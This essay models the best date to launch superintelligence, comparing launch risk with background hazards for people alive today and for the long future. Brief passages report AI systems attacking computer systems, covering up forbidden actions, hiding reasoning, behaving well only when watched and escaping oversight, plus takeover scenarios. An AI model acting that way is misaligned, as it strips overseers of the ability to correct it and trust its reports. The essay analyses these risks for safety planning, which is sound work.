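The last four figures are informed guesses. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do, and civilisation might recover from the kind of collapse Rees had in mind. The totals from Ord and the survey also include the danger from superintelligence itself, so using them as the background hazard would count launch risk twice. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, and his other risks come to about 7% over the century, or just under 0.08% a year. That is close to Stern's figure, but agreement between two guesses is weak evidence.

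In the earlier example of a 5% launch risk, waiting ten years was better for the long future if the background hazard was below about a third of one per cent a year. Every estimate in the table except Rees's is below that level.

Bostrom suggests that AI systems short of superintelligence could raise the risk of death considerably by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, enabling swarms of autonomous drones, or raising the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. They might also speed up medicine, but new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He therefore thinks that if death rates change dramatically around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall.

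In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the risk of running a powerful AI system from the risk of building a stronger one. If developers slow down, they spread the same advances over more months, which leaves the risk of each advance unchanged but gives the systems already in use more time to cause a catastrophe. A complete pause stops the risk from new advances while it lasts, but the risk from deployed systems remains. A pause therefore adds less risk if it happens before dangerous systems are in wide use, or if people switch those systems off.

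Nobody has measured this hazard. Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, humanity has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control during an 18-month rush from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts. The group also proposes limiting each leading company to an existential risk of, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, more than a hundred times Stern's figure. Part of that risk would come from building stronger models, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from a pause. But if the deployed systems alone carried anything like this risk, a year of waiting would be very harmful on both views.

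### Whether the danger will pass

The loss from a long delay depends on whether the background hazard is permanent. If it stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and would almost certainly not last for the billions of years in Bostrom's calculation.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. Even at 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much. An astronomically valuable future therefore requires the risk to fall almost to zero at some point.

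Many people who worry about existential risk believe that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will later fall. Thorstad traces this view to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets discover how to destroy themselves. Some limit what people may do with this knowledge and reach safety, while others perish.

The best launch date depends heavily on how the perils would end. If society would outgrow them without superintelligence after another century of 0.1% annual risk, even waiting forever would lose only about 10% of the future to background hazards. If only superintelligence can end them, the losses keep adding up until the launch.

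Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic argument that society could outgrow the danger, and that faster growth would help. They first suppose that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity's chance of surviving is then e^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the hazards over all future years. If humanity needs 50 years to develop past a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year, the sum is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 4.9%.

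Faster progress may bring more dangerous technologies sooner, which can make it look reckless at the time, but it also shortens the time humanity spends with each of them. Permanent stagnation is the worst option in this model, since a hazard that never falls to zero will eventually destroy us. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might then be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

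This part of the argument doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. For that, they turn to wealth. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to sacrifice more for safety. In their main model the yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people choose to enjoy, and δ̄ is a constant. Society gives up the remaining share, 1 − *x*, for safety, either by spending on it or by banning risky products. A poor society consumes everything it can, and the hazard rises as technology advances. A rich one eventually cuts *x* fast enough to bring the hazard down. The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economists' curve on which a problem such as pollution first grows and then shrinks as a country gets richer.

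Long-term survival is possible in the model only under two conditions. The value of extra consumption has to fall quickly enough that wellbeing has an upper limit. And β has to be greater than α, which means a society can reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the curve. They start it in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard at Stern's 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips a decade of risk. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually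 positive and may well be high.

### Objections to the growth argument

According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but still doubts it. He objected that risk comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's original model, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. For example, a cheaper way to make a deadly virus is dangerous even if nobody's consumption rises.

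Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this criticism applies to an earlier draft. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers part of the objection. But they still have to assume that safety spending can outpace the danger. If some technology is so destructive that no affordable amount of spending can contain it, the curve never turns down. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in 2020 that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy brings much more risk and the returns to research diminish rapidly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a hazard that keeps rising with consumption. Even if the hazard rises so slowly that steady growth adds the same small amount to it each year, the total risk over time grows without limit.

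Rivalry between countries is another problem. One commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries may fund war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The economic model instead assumes a single planner who chooses the best policy for society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth could raise the total risk if policy is bad enough.

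Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises a more basic doubt. Suppose some future invention will destroy humanity soon after anyone discovers it. Moving all progress forward by a year would bring extinction a year closer, so people would lose a year. Faster progress may reduce state risk, but its effect on transition risk is unclear, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree. If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of causing disaster, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk.

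Since launch risk is a transition risk, the growth argument gives little direct reason to hurry. It also concerns advancing all technologies together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that advancing some without the others can make survival less likely. The argument is more relevant to choosing what to pause. A pause that slows the whole economy might prolong the time of perils, while one limited to the most advanced AI would prolong it much less.

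Thorstad concludes more broadly that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support, and that people who think the hazard is high should therefore value the long future less. If he is right, the two views on timing differ less, because the unborn outnumber the living by less. But even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can matter. A 1% chance that humanity reaches safety and lasts for a billion years contributes ten million years to its expected future, while a permanent annual hazard of 0.1% gives an expected future of a thousand years. Anyone who maximises expected value on the total view will therefore still give most weight to the possibility of a very long future. People who distrust bets on small chances of enormous rewards have more reason to agree with Thorstad.

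### Speed and safety in 2003

Bostrom had already noted in *Astronomical Waste* that a delay harms people alive today in a different way. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, he wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. That would be a terrible loss, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have no simple rule for choosing between work on existential risk and work on other problems.

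He argued that forecasts of technology have too poor a record for us to be confident that nobody alive would benefit, and that we should give at least a 1% chance to breakthroughs that stop ageing within our lifetimes. People who survived until then might live for billions of subjective years with much greater mental powers. If the value of extra life and ability doesn't level off, even a 1% chance is worth an enormous amount to someone alive now.

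People alive today can benefit only if they live long enough. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should therefore put more emphasis on speed, and has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe. He concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when speed and safety conflict. He didn't estimate how a person-affecting utilitarian should balance the two risks, which depends on how much each year of delay can improve safety.

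## Estimating how much a delay lowers the risk

To work out how much a delay would lower the risk of launching superintelligence, we need to estimate how dangerous a launch would be today and how fast, if at all, that danger is falling. Many people have published guesses about the danger, but hardly anyone has published a guess about how fast it is falling.

### How dangerous a launch would be

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds. We have only opinions, which range from almost zero to almost certain.

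The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and a minority of much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard University, whose median answer to a similar question was about 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were probably already more worried than most people.

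Individual researchers disagree even more. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50% for human extinction after people lose control of superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, at over 95%. It also notes that many experts give no date, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10% to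 25%.

Two estimates from 2026 are clearer about what they cover. In March, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attributed about three of those five percentage points to AI. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Nolan (2026) reported his comment in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

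*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also reports that many machine learning experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Some low estimates of the risk may therefore be uninformed. But people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it, so their ignorance could result from their low estimates.

To turn a forecast like Hubinger's into a launch risk, we have to divide it by the chance that anyone launches a superintelligence in the period it covers. If there is a 50% chance of a launch within a decade, and all the danger comes from the launch, a 10% chance of catastrophe in that decade implies a launch risk of 20%.

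Forecasts also allow for safety work that nobody has done yet. Ord's estimate of one in ten for this century, for example, assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the risk at 50% for a superintelligence launched in 2022, when researchers had done only limited work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A launch today should likewise be more dangerous than forecasts of the eventual launch suggest.

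### Extinction and loss of control

The AI Impacts question combines extinction and disempowerment. The two may be equally bad for the long-term future, but for someone alive today it matters a lot whether losing control means dying.

Suppose that a launch has the five possible outcomes in the table. The chances are purely illustrative.

| Outcome of the launch | Chance | For people alive today | For humanity's long future |
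|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 6% | Everything lost | Lost |
| Half of all people die, and the survivors rebuild with a safe superintelligence | 4% | Half lost | Kept |
| AI takes control permanently, and people live out ordinary lives | 5% | Almost all of the gain lost | Lost |
| AI takes control permanently, but gives people very long and healthy lives | 5% | Mostly kept | Lost |
| The launch succeeds | 80% | Kept | Kept |

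The launch risk for the long future is 16%, because three of the outcomes destroy that future. The risk for existing people is 8% on Bostrom's measure, which counts only deaths. That figure is too low if a successful launch would give people 1,400 years, because someone who lives out an ordinary 40 years under an AI's control gets only about 3% of that, which is hardly better than dying at launch. Counting the lost years raises the risk for existing people to about 13%.

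An AI takeover might not ruin the long-term future, either. If the AI systems in charge cared about what people value, civilisation could flourish without human control, and someone who holds the total view might not call that a catastrophe. People who think self-government is a large part of what makes the future worth having would disagree.

Humanity could also lose control slowly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes "gradual disempowerment", an idea from Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues. In this scenario, many social systems drift away from human influence, and the danger comes from how they interact. If this took fifty years, most people alive today could enjoy much of the benefit of superintelligence first, but later generations would still lose their future.

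Some surveys ask only about mass deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its forecasters about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Like Bostrom's measure, this question is a better guide to the danger for people alive today than for the long future.

### What could make the risk fall

Alignment research is the most direct way to reduce launch risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives reasons why its pace could change. Researchers probably solve the easiest problems first, which slows later progress. But more people are joining the field, and the work becomes more relevant as researchers learn which techniques the first superintelligence is likely to use. Better models may also interpret instructions more reliably.

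Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks extra time is much more valuable now than it was in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense then, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can study how they arise. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he gives no figure.

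Bostrom points out that safety work can make a system safer and can also show how safe it already is. Testing reduces risk in this second way. In his model of testing, a system with a 50% launch risk fails half its tests, while one with a 5% risk fails one in twenty. If developers think their system is equally likely to be either kind, they estimate its launch risk at 27.5%. A passed test lowers this estimate to about 20%, and a failed test raises it to about 46%.

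Because the test does not change the system, developers who would launch regardless of the result still run a 27.5% risk, while those who launch only after a pass lower it to about 20%. Bostrom therefore stresses that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

Better institutions could make companies more willing to address serious problems they find. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access to AI companies, much like employees have, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and he wants those countries' governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. If these measures worked, fear that a competitor might launch first would be less likely to lead a company to ignore a serious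 problem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Choices certainly affect the risk, but they may not be enough to make it very small. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even careful developers will face a high risk.

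### How waiting could fail to help

Some critics of a pause worry about an overhang, a stock of computing power and better algorithms that developers build up but cannot yet use. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year. If governments ban larger runs for three years while chip factories keep working, the first run after the ban could use 27 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Algorithms that researchers invented during the pause would make the jump even larger.

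Without the pause, developers would have built intermediate models. Safety researchers could have studied each one, and minor accidents might have revealed problems before they became catastrophic. After a sudden jump, researchers would have to learn about a far more powerful system all at once.

The overhang is a good reason to end a pause gradually, but a weaker reason not to pause at all. Even after the jump, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, and it might well be less advanced, since companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for larger models. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would leave a much smaller overhang, though it would be harder to enforce.

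A pause could also let less careful developers take the lead. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk by launching now and an 8% risk by launching after a year's pause, while a careless competitor would run a 40% risk. If the pause gives the competitor a one-in-ten chance of launching first, the overall risk rises to 11.2%. The pause lowers the risk only if that chance is below about 6%.

Many people in the industry believe something like this. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's comment, said that the company's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect no competitor to act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei worries that authoritarian states will build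 powerful AI first if others stop.

The argument is sound if a pause would change who launches first. But every company can make this argument about its competitors and has a financial interest in believing it. The argument also applies mainly to a pause by one company or country. If all the leading developers slowed down together, the careless ones would gain much less, although whether governments could arrange this is a political question.

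Safety research may also stall if researchers lack access to capable systems. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system directly. If he is right, a year's pause at that point would lower the risk more than a year's pause now. During a pause today, researchers could still study current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But what they learn might not apply to superintelligence, and nobody can check until a much more capable system exists.

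### The search for a yearly rate

Nobody has measured how much the risk of launching superintelligence falls in a year. To measure it, researchers would need to repeatedly estimate the danger of an immediate launch as safety work advances. Survey researchers ask about the eventual outcome instead.

The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in a 2016 survey, and AI Impacts got a median of 5% for extinction or similar outcomes in both 2022 and 2023. Safety could have improved every year without changing these results, because forecasters who expect safety research to continue already allow for it in their estimates. Those estimates should fall only if the research goes better than they expected.

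*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a yearly figure, which it openly presents as a guess. It assumes that each year of alignment research lowers launch risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50% in 2022, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. The first year's drop is 2% of the starting risk. If the risk instead fell by 2% of its current level every year, it would still be about 18% after fifty years. Estimates for long delays therefore depend heavily on the shape of the risk curve, which nobody knows.

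Research teams' plans give some indirect evidence. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside AI models by breaking them into parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025).

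Lindsey gives urgent reasons for Anthropic's change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so researchers need to find out why. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

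Practical work of this kind may well reduce risk sooner than the search for complete understanding would have. But a full account of how a model works might have let developers check a superintelligence's goals before launch, and such an account now looks further away. The shift to practical work is therefore some evidence of faster safety progress over the next year or two, but not evidence of faster progress over the next twenty years.

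Other evidence is just as mixed. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could get past Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that safety research can move quickly when the target is clear, but it concerns people misusing AI, which is easier to test for than whether a superintelligence would turn against us.

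*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Marks says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Better statistics on AI development may help, but they won't tell us how quickly a delay lowers the risk. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Better oversight would probably lower launch risk, but nobody knows by how much.

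### Values for the calculation

For launch risk today, reasonable low, middle and high values are 5%, 20% and 50%. The low value is the median from the AI Impacts surveys. The middle value follows from Hubinger's minimum of 10% if there is an even chance of a launch within the decade, and it is within the range company heads have mentioned. The high value matches Hinton's estimate and the 2022 guess. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy would consider even 50% much too low.

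Ideally, the two views would use different values, but no survey separates the outcomes well enough to provide them. The corrections would also go in opposite directions, because a takeover that gives people long lives is worse for the long future, while a disaster from which humanity recovers is worse for people alive today. This report therefore uses the same three values for both views. Anyone who thinks that AI systems in control would keep people alive and healthy would have reason to use lower values for people alive today.

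The values for safety progress are 2%, 10% and 30% a year. The low value comes from the 2022 guess of one percentage point out of fifty. The high value comes from reading Amodei's "greatly reduce" as halving the risk in two years, which is a fall of 29% a year. The middle value has no source. It lies between the other two and would halve the risk in a little under seven years.

The table shows how many percentage points the first year of waiting takes off launch risk for each combination.

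| Launch risk today | Falls by 2% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 15 |

The largest figure is 150 times the smallest. The combinations are not equally likely, because if alignment is very hard, launch risk is probably high and progress is probably slow. People who are most worried about a launch may therefore expect one year of waiting to lower the risk by less than the figure in the bottom right corner.

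Estimates of launch risk should rise if models behave well in tests but pursue other goals when nothing indicates that they are being watched. The estimates should fall if researchers can predict a new model's behavior before they train it, and if their predictions stay accurate as models become more capable.

Safety progress would be faster if AI systems could do alignment research that people can check, or if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's intentions. It would be slower if oversight kept getting harder or if a pause cut researchers off from the systems they need to study. If a pause gave the lead to careless developers, the rate of progress could be negative, meaning that waiting would make the launch more dangerous.

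## Calculating the best launch date from each viewpoint

Before looking for the best date, Bostrom answers an easier question: would people alive today live longer, on average, if humanity launched superintelligence immediately or if it never did? On his estimates, an average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years after a successful launch. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, an average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. Launching is better than never launching if

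(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any launch risk below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, launching gives people 140 expected years, more than three times as many as never launching.

His general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now then beats never launching if

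*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Making life after the launch twice as good raises the cut-off only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it was already close to 100%. The length of life matters much more. If a successful launch gives people 60 years instead of 40, as in his more modest case, the cut-off falls to 33%, or to 67% if those years are twice as good.

Several readers of the forum version objected to this reasoning. One proposed a different deal, in which the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% about 1,400 years of life each. By the inequality, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, but the reader expected nearly everyone to find it horrible. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge allowing technology to advance differently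 from holding a lottery that kills people, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

His reply is fair, but an average life expectancy doesn't show how likely each outcome is. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everybody at once would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Someone could refuse that gamble without misunderstanding the numbers.

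Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking everything on a slim chance of immortality. If success meant 1,400 years of life, the gamble would be justified only with a chance of success above about 3%, and no alchemist's elixir had odds close to that. For a million years, a chance of one in 25,000 would be enough. The objection is therefore stronger against people who expect superintelligence to bring almost endless life.

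The inequality is also of very little use for deciding when to launch. Suppose launch risk is 90% today and will be 80% next year. Launching today gives people 140 expected years, which is much better than never launching. But waiting a year gives them about 274, because it doubles the chance of success while only one person in forty dies in that year.

### A falling launch risk

To compare dates, we need to know the launch risk at each of them. The simplest assumption is that safety research lowers it by the same proportion every year:

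*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *t* is the number of years humanity waits, and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If launch risk falls by 5% a year, *r* is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. This is slightly more than 0.05 because the formula treats the fall as continuous rather than yearly. A 50% risk then falls to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten.

Two models use this curve to find the best launch date. In Binder's 2021 model, the best date is the one that gives humanity the greatest chance of a long future, while in the model from Bostrom's 2026 paper, it is the one that gives people alive today the most years of life.

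### The best date for the long future

Let *h* be the background existential hazard. The chance that humanity gets through a wait of *t* years without an existential catastrophe is e^(−*ht*), and the chance that the launch then succeeds is 1 − *p*(*t*). Binder's model multiplies the two to get humanity's overall chance of keeping its long future:

*V*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting increases the second factor and reduces the first. To find the date at which they balance, consider waiting a little longer. Launch risk falls at a rate of *rp*, which is the benefit. The harm is the hazard *h*, but a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would otherwise have succeeded, so its size is *h*(1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

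*rp* > *h*(1 − *p*).

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the launch threshold:

*p** = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

Humanity should launch as soon as launch risk is at or below the threshold. With safety progress of 5% a year and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.051), or about 1.9%. So even someone who cares only about the long future should not wait for a launch to become perfectly safe.

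In a footnote, Bostrom describes Binder's result as a rule to wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Safety improvement here means growth in the chance of success, not the fall in launch risk. At a launch risk of 1.9%, the chance of success is 98.1%, and another year of research raises that chance by about 0.1% of its value, which matches the background hazard of 0.1%.

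The formula also implies that waiting another year is better for the long future if the delay would lower launch risk by more percentage points than the background hazard adds. Even a 5% launch risk that falls by only 2% of its value a year drops by 0.1 percentage points in the first year, about the same as the hazard Stern assumed.

Once we know the threshold, the length of the wait follows from the curve:

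*t** = (1/*r*) ln(*p*₀/*p**).

The model assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard for good, that all successful futures are equally valuable, and that nothing before the launch matters except survival. It also assumes that someone will be able to launch whenever they choose.

### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom's basic model has the same structure but counts expected years of life. With a launch after *t* years, an average person can expect

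*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1/*m*₁ years they can expect to live after a success.

Waiting a little longer again lowers launch risk at a rate of *rp*. But now people die at a rate of *m*₀ during the wait, and each death matters to the extent that the launch would have succeeded. The survivors also get some extra ordinary life before the launch. One ordinary year is only 1/1,400 of the life that follows a success, which is *m*₁. So waiting is worthwhile as long as

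*rp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*),

and the launch threshold is

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If we ignore *m*₁, which is very small, this is Binder's formula with background mortality in place of the background existential hazard. Gan also treats the two models as sharing one condition, which weighs the safety gained from a delay against the longer exposure to danger. If there is no safety progress (*r* = 0), the threshold becomes 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, or 97.1%, so the now-or-never inequality is the special case in which waiting cannot help.

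In this model, recalculating the best launch date each year does not postpone the launch forever, though one reader of the forum version worried that it would. The threshold stays the same while launch risk keeps falling, so if the best wait is three years now, it will be two years when recalculated a year later. A real population might keep postponing for other reasons, such as a growing share of young people.

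### A worked example

Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. With Bostrom's death rates, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, so the threshold for people alive today is (0.0250 − 0.0007)/(0.0250 + 0.0513), or about 32%. The risk falls to that threshold in about nine years.

They should stop waiting then because another year would bring no net gain. It would lower launch risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. A launch would have saved 68% of them, which makes the loss 1.7 percentage points. The extra year of ordinary life makes up the small difference.

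From the viewpoint of all future people, the best launch date depends heavily on the background existential hazard. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 1.9% and the best launch date is 64 years away. If it is 1% a year, the threshold is 16% and the best launch date is 22 years away.

If there were no background hazards, humanity would lose only a billionth of the future's value for each year it waited, because the stars would go unused. The same formula applies, with one billionth in place of *h*. Humanity should then wait about 330 years, until launch risk is about one in fifty million.

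The table shows how each of these dates would work out from both viewpoints. The last two columns give the chance that humanity keeps its long future.

| Launch after | Launch risk | Expected years for people alive today | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 50% | 700 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 32% | 774 | 68% | 63% |
| 22 years | 16% | 694 | 82% | 67% |
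| 64 years | 1.9% | 309 | 92% | 52% |
| 330 years | 0.000002% | 40 | 72% | 4% |

If the hazard is 0.1% a year, launching after 9 years instead of 64 lowers humanity's chance of a long future from 92% to 68%. Waiting 64 years reduces an average person's life expectancy by 465 years, because four out of five people alive today would die before the launch.

Small errors in the date matter little. People alive today would lose only about 12 of their 774 expected years if the launch came after 5 years or after 13. With a hazard of 0.1%, any launch between 40 and 90 years from now keeps humanity's chance within about two percentage points of the best possible. The two views disagree by far more than these margins.

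We can calculate the disagreement directly. The wait on each view is the time launch risk takes to fall to that view's threshold, so the extra wait for the long future is the time it takes to fall from one threshold to the other:

extra wait = (1/*r*) ln(*p**ₑ/*p**ₗ),

where *p**ₑ is the threshold for existing people and *p**ₗ is the one for the long future. In the example, the first is almost 17 times the second, and at 5% a year it takes 55 years for launch risk to fall by that factor.

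The starting risk does not appear in this formula, so it doesn't affect the gap as long as both views favour some delay. A different starting risk can, however, change whether each view favours delay at all. The next table repeats the calculation for a launch risk of 10% today.

| What matters about waiting | Launch threshold | Wait if launch risk is 50% today | Wait if launch risk is 10% today |
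|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 32% | 9 years | None |
| A background existential hazard of 1% a year | 16% | 22 years | None |
| A background existential hazard of 0.1% a year | 1.9% | 64 years | 32 years |
| Only the unused stars | 0.000002% | About 330 years | About 300 years |

At a starting risk of 10%, people alive today do best with an immediate launch, which gives them 1,260 expected years. Someone who cares about the long future should also want to launch immediately if they believe the hazard is 1% a year, but should want to wait three decades if they believe it is 0.1%.

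The dates for the unused stars are unrealistic because they depend on safety research continuing to cut the remaining risk by 5% every year for three centuries.

### Why the long future usually justifies a longer wait

The thresholds are far apart mainly because *h* is much smaller than *m*₀. Background mortality includes the yearly chance of human extinction, which would kill everyone alive, but it also includes cancer, heart disease and everything else that kills people one at a time. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and consists entirely of extinction risks, it accounts for only one twenty-fifth of the 2.5% background mortality that Bostrom assumes.

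A similar difference appears in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the risk of death makes people impatient. For purely selfish people, a yearly chance of their own death and an equal yearly chance of human extinction increase impatience by the same amount. People who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own death, but not against extinction, by having children. The insurance is only partial because a child inherits about half of each parent's genes. People with this concern for descendants would plausibly want a launch date between the two in the worked example.

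Existential catastrophes that leave everybody alive count towards *h* but not towards *m*₀, so *h* could in principle be the larger of the two. For the long future to favour the earlier launch, *h* would have to be greater than

*r*(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₁).

In the worked example this is about 2.4% a year, more than three times the rate implied by Rees's estimate for the collapse of civilisation. Unless AI systems short of superintelligence make the world drastically more dangerous, people who care about the long future should want to wait at least as long as those who care only about people alive today.

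*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a simpler rule: delay lowers total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks. The comparison is useful, but a high launch risk is a reason to wait only if that risk is falling. The case for waiting therefore depends on the product of launch risk and the rate of safety progress.

### Other values for risk and progress

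A single example could mislead, so the table below repeats the calculation for the low, middle and high values of launch risk and safety progress. Each cell gives the best wait for people alive today, then the best wait for the long future with a hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Launch risk today | Falls by 2% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None; 3 years | None; 16 years | None; 8 years |
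| 20% | None; 72 years | 8 months; 29 years | 3 years; 12 years |
| 50% | None; 117 years | 9 years; 38 years | 6 years; 15 years |

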